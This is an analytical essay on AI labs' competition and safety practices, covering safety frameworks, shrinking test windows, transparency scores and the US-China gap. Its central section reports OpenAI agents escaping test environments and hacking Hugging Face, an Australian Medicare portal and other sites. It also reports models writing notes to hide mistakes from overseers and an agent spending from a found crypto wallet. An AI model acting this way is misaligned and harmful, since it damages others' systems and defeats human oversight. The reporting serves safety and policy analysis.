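The reasoning works best for misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, refusing him elsewhere achieves little, and the filters that block him will also block some legitimate scientists. But this holds only if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to get, and stays available. A rival can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards within weeks, and OpenAI's clause doesn't provide for restoring OpenAI's own safeguards when that happens.

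Five companies could each correctly conclude that their own release adds little danger, yet together create a lot of it. OpenAI promises to be more careful than the careless rival, but that is a low standard if the rival is the worst in the industry, as it may be. Anthropic fears that the least careful developers will set the pace if it pauses, but they will also set it if every other company judges its own safety by comparison with them.

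The argument is much weaker when the danger is that people lose control of the AI. A rival's badly controlled model does not make a second one safer, and the second adds another chance of disaster. Google's framework partly reflects this. It lists rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misuse, but not in the corresponding list for models that might undermine human control. OpenAI's clause makes no such distinction and also covers AI self-improvement. To excuse a release in that area, OpenAI would need to assume something like what Tan's model assumes, that the rival's AI will cause the same catastrophe whatever anyone else does.

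Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's rewritten policy but came to view it more positively. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather have an honest account of the company's constraints than a promise it will not keep. But a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. They also argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

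Anthropic can fairly defend dropping a promise it did not expect to keep as the honest thing to do, but that does not excuse letting people believe for more than two years that the promise was binding. Anthropic also changed its policy before it had to. Even in the July version, it says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

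OpenAI has since moved in the other direction at least once, slowing work on a model under its safety framework while competing with other developers. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let other work on Astra continue, so whether it fully complied depends on whether the new controls met that standard.

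### Why testing has become shorter

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with months previously. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. That spring Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card, Google's name for a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card for it in August.

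OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is reasonable, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested should add little risk, but it lets the company decide which releases need a card. Publishing a card late is harder to defend, because the model is already in use by the time anyone outside the company can question the tests.

In July 2026, outside testers described similar pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model and reached its usage cap before they could finish a thorough test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", and attributed the short windows and limited access to that dependence. Axios did not count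 how many testers had these problems, and testers have an interest in better access, but their accounts fit what Brundage found in the companies' own descriptions.

Shorter testing times could have causes other than competition. OpenAI says that new training methods let it improve models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up. It runs these tests on every model its framework covers, but does slower work, such as testing by human experts or laboratory studies, only when its Safety Advisory Group asks for it. Companies also reuse safeguards from one model to the next. Many releases are minor updates, and Google repeats its full assessment only if a new version is meaningfully more capable. The average testing time per release can therefore fall even if major models get as much testing as before.

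A change in Anthropic's testing schedule shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives from such changes. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, the company extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says it did this to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but the change also let models improve for longer before the company had to test them again.

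Better evidence would show whether automation or competition explains the shorter testing windows. If automation is the cause, companies should be running at least as many tests as before, and the slow human work on major models should take about as long as it used to. If competition is the cause, testing should shrink when a rival is about to launch, and managers are probably refusing testers' requests for more time. Companies have the records that would show this, including planned launch dates, hours spent and requests for delay, and could give them to an auditor without revealing anything about how a model works.

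Automation inside a company also cannot explain why outsiders have to share one capped connection. A shortage of computing power or fear of leaks could explain it, though competition contributes to both.

Testers also learn less from the same amount of time than they used to. Models increasingly recognize tests and cheat on them, so a good score on an automated test is weaker evidence than it was. Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a proposed test in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

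Some evaluators therefore want testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organization, argues that a capable model with bad aims could cause harm long before release. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

Based on the reports, at least some testers probably have less time than they used to. Competition is probably part of the reason, since people involved in the process said so, but nobody has published the records that would show how much it contributed.

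### Scores for transparency

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including information about training data, the model itself and its use. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others can build on.) The index, run by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, is the fullest regular comparison of company disclosures. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, with help from an AI agent. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company can earn points by honestly describing a poor practice.

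The average score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024 but 4 points higher than in 2023. (Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives the average as 40.) IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

Companies changed less than the 17-point fall suggests, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, all with low scores. Without those four, the average would have been about 50. Even so, Mistral, a French developer, fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM and the business-software company Writer rose significantly. Cooperation also dropped, which stricter scoring cannot explain. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74 percent agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Anthropic prepared a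 report in 2024 but not in 2025.

It is less clear that competition caused the decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that companies lack incentives to be highly transparent. Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind the index, concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The gap between scores of 95 and 14 supports that view. But IBM is not trying to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose by describing its methods. Google, OpenAI and xAI are trying to, and they earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. The index also dates quickly. The models it scored, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all since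 superseded.

Secrecy makes it hard to apply clauses that let a company change its safety policy when a competitor moves ahead. According to Stanford HAI, xAI disclosed nothing about its model's risks or what it did to reduce them. A competitor trying to "rigorously confirm" that xAI's safeguards were weaker, as OpenAI's standard requires, would have little evidence, since a company that publishes nothing may have weak safeguards or may just not have described them. OpenAI's standard of proof is the right one, but companies would have to tell each other much more before anyone could meet it.

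### Can competition raise standards?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also push companies to be safer, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company that develops a good safety technique can publish it for others to adopt, and responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the same practices. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real", but considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it.

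The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But Amodei's account of it is hard to check. He does not say what X was or which company took it up, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He is also crediting his own company with a good influence.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind was third, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among the later adopters. OpenAI's framework also contains direct evidence of imitation, in a footnote saying that two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy.

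The practice of publishing safety frameworks spread, and Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but that does not show that companies adopted it to compete for recruits or customers. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind, and governments also asked for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. That promise probably explains many of the later frameworks better than the loss of job candidates does.

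The index provides some evidence that customers influence how much companies disclose. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and scored about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models, perhaps because business customers insist on knowing what they are buying. But other companies did not all follow IBM's example. IBM scored 10 points more than the best company of 2024, while the companies in second and third place scored lower than those in the same places that year.

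Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Anthropic once promised to pause, but dropped the promise because it could not count on rivals to do the same. It would not have needed to if the race to the top were strong enough to spread such demanding precautions. Anthropic's current policy has the same limit. The company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable or lower, but does not promise to delay a model to do so.

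Imitation can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken them without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic has also begun to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access much like an employee's. This demands more than publishing a policy, and outsiders will be able to see which rivals do the same.

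## OpenAI's agent incidents and when the public learned of them

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of their isolated environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI has since published many of the dates, and the Australian government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about one case. These records let readers distinguish how long OpenAI took to notice what its agents had done from how long it took to tell anyone.

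### Hugging Face

The first signs of the best-known incident came in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store on May 12, and by May 26 agents had internet access that OpenAI had not intended. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. But when the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant. Staff closed some gaps and restarted the tests.

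The agents were stuck on a very hard cybersecurity test, and some looked for answers elsewhere. Between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, by which time the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network. Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, and OpenAI publicly admitted its role the next day. It published a full report on August 26, the same day as an independent one by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group.

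OpenAI acknowledged its role about a day after it understood what had happened. It had a strong reason to be quick, because Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the break-in and someone else might have traced it to OpenAI. The long delay came earlier, when nearly eight weeks passed between the team's observations in late May and the alarm.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the released emails and texts, reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient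 records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, after a search through billions of training and test runs. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there checked the inbox once a day and read the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government told the public on September 23, US time.

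About 97 days passed between the intrusion and the announcement. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew and did not tell Australia. The Australian government accounted for the last 13 days, some of which its technicians needed to check the claim. The released messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so both the company and the government were trying to manage the timing.

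Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is less convincing because the email was only five paragraphs long and lacked detail, though it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles says Altman did not mention the breach.

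### What outsiders found first

OpenAI's agents also wrote at least 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on September 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day.

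Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI replied that it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and that it had already published similar examples. It had handled Hugging Face as a security breach, for which companies have an established procedure. The two incidents do differ, since spam on an abandoned website hurts hardly anyone. But agents had also used other people's systems to pass messages before the Hugging Face break-in, so the wiki was useful evidence for anyone trying to judge the danger.

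Nearly three weeks later, the research group Transluce reported further activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. According to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had attacked two more Australian government sites, the public data platform Data USA and a university's digital library. It had strong evidence of hacking attempts from March and weaker evidence from November 2025. It also found signs of similar activity until at least September 16, about a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls. The agents had been assigned to look up ordinary data, a task unrelated to cybersecurity, and tried hacking when the public pages did not provide the data.

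By then, OpenAI had begun to publish cases itself. On September 16 it released a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, with six examples, and called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In one example, a model in training left itself notes not to be subservient to humans. OpenAI counted 27 such notes, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Another model wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes from the people overseeing it.

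By October 16 the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the latest four all happened in June, and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

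| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 10 to 13 | July 20, with early signs in late May | July 16 (the break-in) and July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 (Services Australia) and September 23 (the public) |
| German wiki | By August | Weeks before September 4 | September 4, from independent researchers |
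| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Mid-October |
| AI grader that tried to file fraudulent reports | October 6 | By mid-October | By mid-October |

The grader case became public within ten days, far sooner than the June cases. We would expect quick disclosure if the new monitoring works, but one case does not establish a trend.

The list will probably get longer. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was still working through about 50 petabytes of data, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In early October, Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). The review was unfinished, so his statement could cover only what OpenAI had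 found so far.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

On September 29 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the incidents. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response. In the same story, outside researchers said OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed staff messages and could expose customers' chat logs. Business Standard reprinted the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

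OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acts promptly on flaws that researchers report. He also said the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. His reply, which does not dispute the emails, appears in Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

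OpenAI's own investigation supports the employees' main point. The company had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs, but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. OpenAI has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the version available in July might have done worse. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to test with fewer safeguards, since it wanted to know the full extent of what the models could do, but having fewer safeguards was also a reason to watch the models more closely.

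The emails still do not prove that a release deadline caused the break-in. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In their reply, as the newspaper describes it, the executives mentioned a schedule but no competitor. The link to competition comes from Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, who described OpenAI's security as typical of a laboratory that had grown very fast over four years and cared more about beating rivals than about strengthening its infrastructure. His view is plausible and fits what testers told Axios about shrinking test windows, but it is an outsider's judgment.

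### How governments responded, and what happened at other companies

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

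OpenAI apologised on September 28 and promised money for cyber defences and a local response team, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on October 6.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to Euronews. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month.

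Anthropic is a subject of those inquiries because other companies' agents escaped too. According to Yang, Google, Meta and Anthropic have each disclosed that their most capable systems left a test environment and attacked outside computers without the company's knowledge. OpenAI has reported the most cases, and experts consider some of them the most troubling. But the number a company reports depends on how hard it looks, how much it publishes and how its models behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who often criticises the company, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but said the other AI companies were not much better.

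Anthropic told the October hearing in Australia that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic was judging its own models from its own records, and Transluce had just shown that outsiders could find activity that OpenAI had not disclosed.

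### Why OpenAI was slow

Much of the delay occurred because OpenAI was slow to discover the incidents. It did not know about most of the June cases until August or later. Its automated graders also missed some of the evidence. In the hospital data case, a grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. Checking billions of old runs takes a long time, but OpenAI had to do it only because nobody had monitored them closely at the time. OpenAI also admits that poor internal communication made the Hugging Face incident worse.

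The need to investigate is a much weaker excuse for the 29 days or more between the discovery of the Medicare breach and the email to Australia. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. It had told Hugging Face within about a day. One difference is that Hugging Face already knew about its break-in, while Australia didn't know about the breach. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if OpenAI discloses incidents quickly only when the victim is already looking for the culprit, it can't be relied on for warnings.

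Legal caution may have delayed disclosure, though there is no direct evidence that it did. According to The Next Web, 15 American states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about Hugging Face, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. Lawyers often advise clients in that position to say little. An OpenAI spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation of the wiki incident. That statement does not establish what the team advised about publishing one.

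OpenAI emphasises the lack of a common standard for reporting misalignment. However, it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to regulators rather than the public. If the Medicare breach counted as serious and the five days started on August 12, the report would have been due by August 17. The wiki posts fit neither category well, so OpenAI's complaint is fair in that case. The lack of a rule allowed OpenAI to stay silent, but doing so was still its choice. Australia would have wanted to know that someone had been inside a government server, however misalignment was defined.

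Competition probably did more to cause the incidents than to delay the disclosures. The emails are good evidence that OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of monitoring, and better monitoring would have shortened the longest delays. There is much less evidence that OpenAI kept quiet to protect its position against Anthropic or Google. After the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI also accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing important parts of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A team inside the company had seen some of the warning signs in May, but OpenAI did not slow down until the incident was public.

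### What aviation does differently

In 1974 a United Airlines crew nearly hit a mountain in Virginia on the approach to Dulles airport. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died. The American government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and mechanics have reported near misses since 1976, and competing airlines can all read the results.

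People use the system partly because it protects them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, collects the reports and removes the names before it shares them. Aviation also has internationally agreed definitions of an accident and a serious incident, so an airline cannot avoid an inquiry into a near collision by calling it a research finding.

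AI has no incident reporting system on the scale of aviation's. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that AI incident reporting was not yet in wide use and that there was little guidance on how to organise it. With a system like aviation's, the OpenAI team that saw agents passing messages in May could have reported this to a neutral body, which could have warned Google, Meta and Anthropic without naming OpenAI.

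Parts of aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy. A report about an escaped agent may show rivals what an unreleased AI model can do, the problem described in Ding's model, whereas a near-miss report reveals little about an airline's plans. Removing the company's name helps less when only a handful of companies could have built the AI model. Protection from punishment also suits an individual employee better than a corporation that has broken into a government server. Aviation deals with this by separating near misses from serious events. Airlines must immediately notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious incidents, but can report other events in confidence.

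## How far the United States leads China, and what the lead can justify

On September 12, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI laboratory said they would support a coordinated slowdown in AI development. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also argued that winning would help deal with AI's dangers, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended minimal regulation the same weekend, according to Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*.

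House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants to stay ahead of China, but he thinks AI laboratories should be responsible for what they create, which leaves room for some regulation. Qi (2026) cites Reuters for both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

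The argument for deploying fast has four premises: the American lead is small enough to lose, it matters greatly which country reaches the most powerful AI first, China would not slow down if the United States did, and regulation would slow American companies. Trump makes this argument while also claiming that the United States leads "by a lot", but a big lead would leave time for caution. The argument is strongest if the lead is a few weeks, and it weakens with each additional month.

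The argument that being first matters depends mostly on how fast AI is improving. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a country eight months ahead has AI that can handle tasks four times as long. If that AI also does much of the research on its successors, the lead could grow instead of fading. But winning makes AI safer only if the winner uses its lead to be careful, which means slowing down at some point.

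### DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the fear of losing the lead

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company few people outside the industry had heard of, released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026), US technology shares lost $1 trillion in value. Investors had assumed that a leading model needed an enormous budget. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, though that figure excluded earlier research and chip purchases. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

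People drew opposite lessons from how close DeepSeek had come with so few advanced chips. Some thought the United States might have to avoid any rule that slowed its own developers, while others thought it might need to enforce its limits on chip exports properly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) warned against overreacting. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep a more important advantage because it owned far more chips, and better ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested DeepSeek's models and found that they trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, though DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

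The alarm returned on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* describes "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

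A week after the release, the British and American governments published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never used one to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

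The governments called these results preliminary. They ran only a few tests on K3, and they switched off the safeguards on the American models, so they were comparing K3 with versions the public cannot use. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A much weaker model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than one that refuses to help.

### Estimating the gap in months

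CAISI's most detailed estimate of the gap comes from its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students taking an exam. It assumed that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is one half when the two are equal. Fitting these numbers to the results of many models on many tasks gives each model a single score. CAISI could then look up when American models had reached the same score, and found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was some eight months old. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher than V4. On CAISI's scale, that makes its odds of solving a given task more than twelve times as good.

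DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI found a larger gap mainly because it used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Strong models get similar scores on tests that are easy for them, and developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, but it is part of a government that is in the race, and outsiders cannot check its private tests.

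Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index by a similar method. From 2023 to the end of 2025, an American model always led the index, and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. So RAND's prediction of Chinese parity in 2025 did not come true, at least on this measure. The gap may have narrowed since. In 2026 open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have been four months behind closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

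Two indexes gave scaling01 very different estimates of how far behind Kimi K3 was. K3 was about six weeks behind on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to short coding jobs and work by agents. On Epoch's index it was about five months behind, by scaling01's own early calculation. Moonshot released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. A forum user replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, pointed out that the new model scored 162 on Epoch's index, a score an American model had first passed on April 23.

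| Chinese model | Who measured it, and how | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at each date, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, its own index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek, benchmarks of its choice | About 2 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
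| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | A forum user, Epoch AI's index | 6 months |

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government deciding whether to slow down needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. In July, scaling01 projected from the overall Chinese trend that in March 2027 Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. A separate projection for Moonshot alone gave late December 2026, with a 90 percent range that began on November 7.

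Both forecasts already look too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162, slightly above the 161 that scaling01 had estimated for Mythos Preview, and Moonshot reached that score about six and a half months after Anthropic's announcement. The 161 is a rough estimate, so the timing could be off by weeks or more. Anthropic's staff, however, had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, and the lag counted from then is eight months. Estimates based on public releases leave out this kind of head start, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well.

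A lead of about six months, give or take two, fits most of this evidence. The estimates of a few weeks come from tests that developers chose themselves or that measure everyday usefulness, and they are weak evidence about the lead in abilities such as hacking.

### Benchmarks, computing power and adoption

An average gap between American and Chinese models conceals large differences between tasks. In the week that K3 came first in front-end coding, it scored about 39 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90, according to The Decoder. Of the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for K3, scaling01 noted that 24 were for vision or work by agents, and none were for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

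Percentages are even less informative, because whether a percentage gap is large depends on the scale. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. K3's win in front-end coding, which The Decoder described as a wide margin, was a score of 1,679 against 1,631, also a gap of about 3 percent.

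The American lead looks much bigger when measured in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at about nine to one. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Benchmarks don't measure this advantage because they test one copy of a model at a time, while a country with nine times the computing power can run roughly nine times as many copies for AI research, office work or military planning. Parrack therefore thinks the United States could give up a few months of its research lead and still be far stronger than China.

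Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. Pooling would help China, but perhaps not enough. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China. The objection that export controls might fail is more serious, because the whole argument depends on China remaining short of chips.

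China does best on adoption. A country six months behind can still supply the models that much of the world uses to build its products. When K3 came out, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's comparison of text models and cost 40 percent less, as Axios reported, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. China also has many strong developers. Gul counts three leading companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

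Capability and computing power matter most for the risk of a Chinese cyberattack, while adoption matters for the risk that Chinese censorship will spread through cheap models. Slowing work on the most advanced American models would affect adoption only indirectly, since customers who choose Chinese models for their price or openness are not waiting for a stronger American one.

### The missile gap

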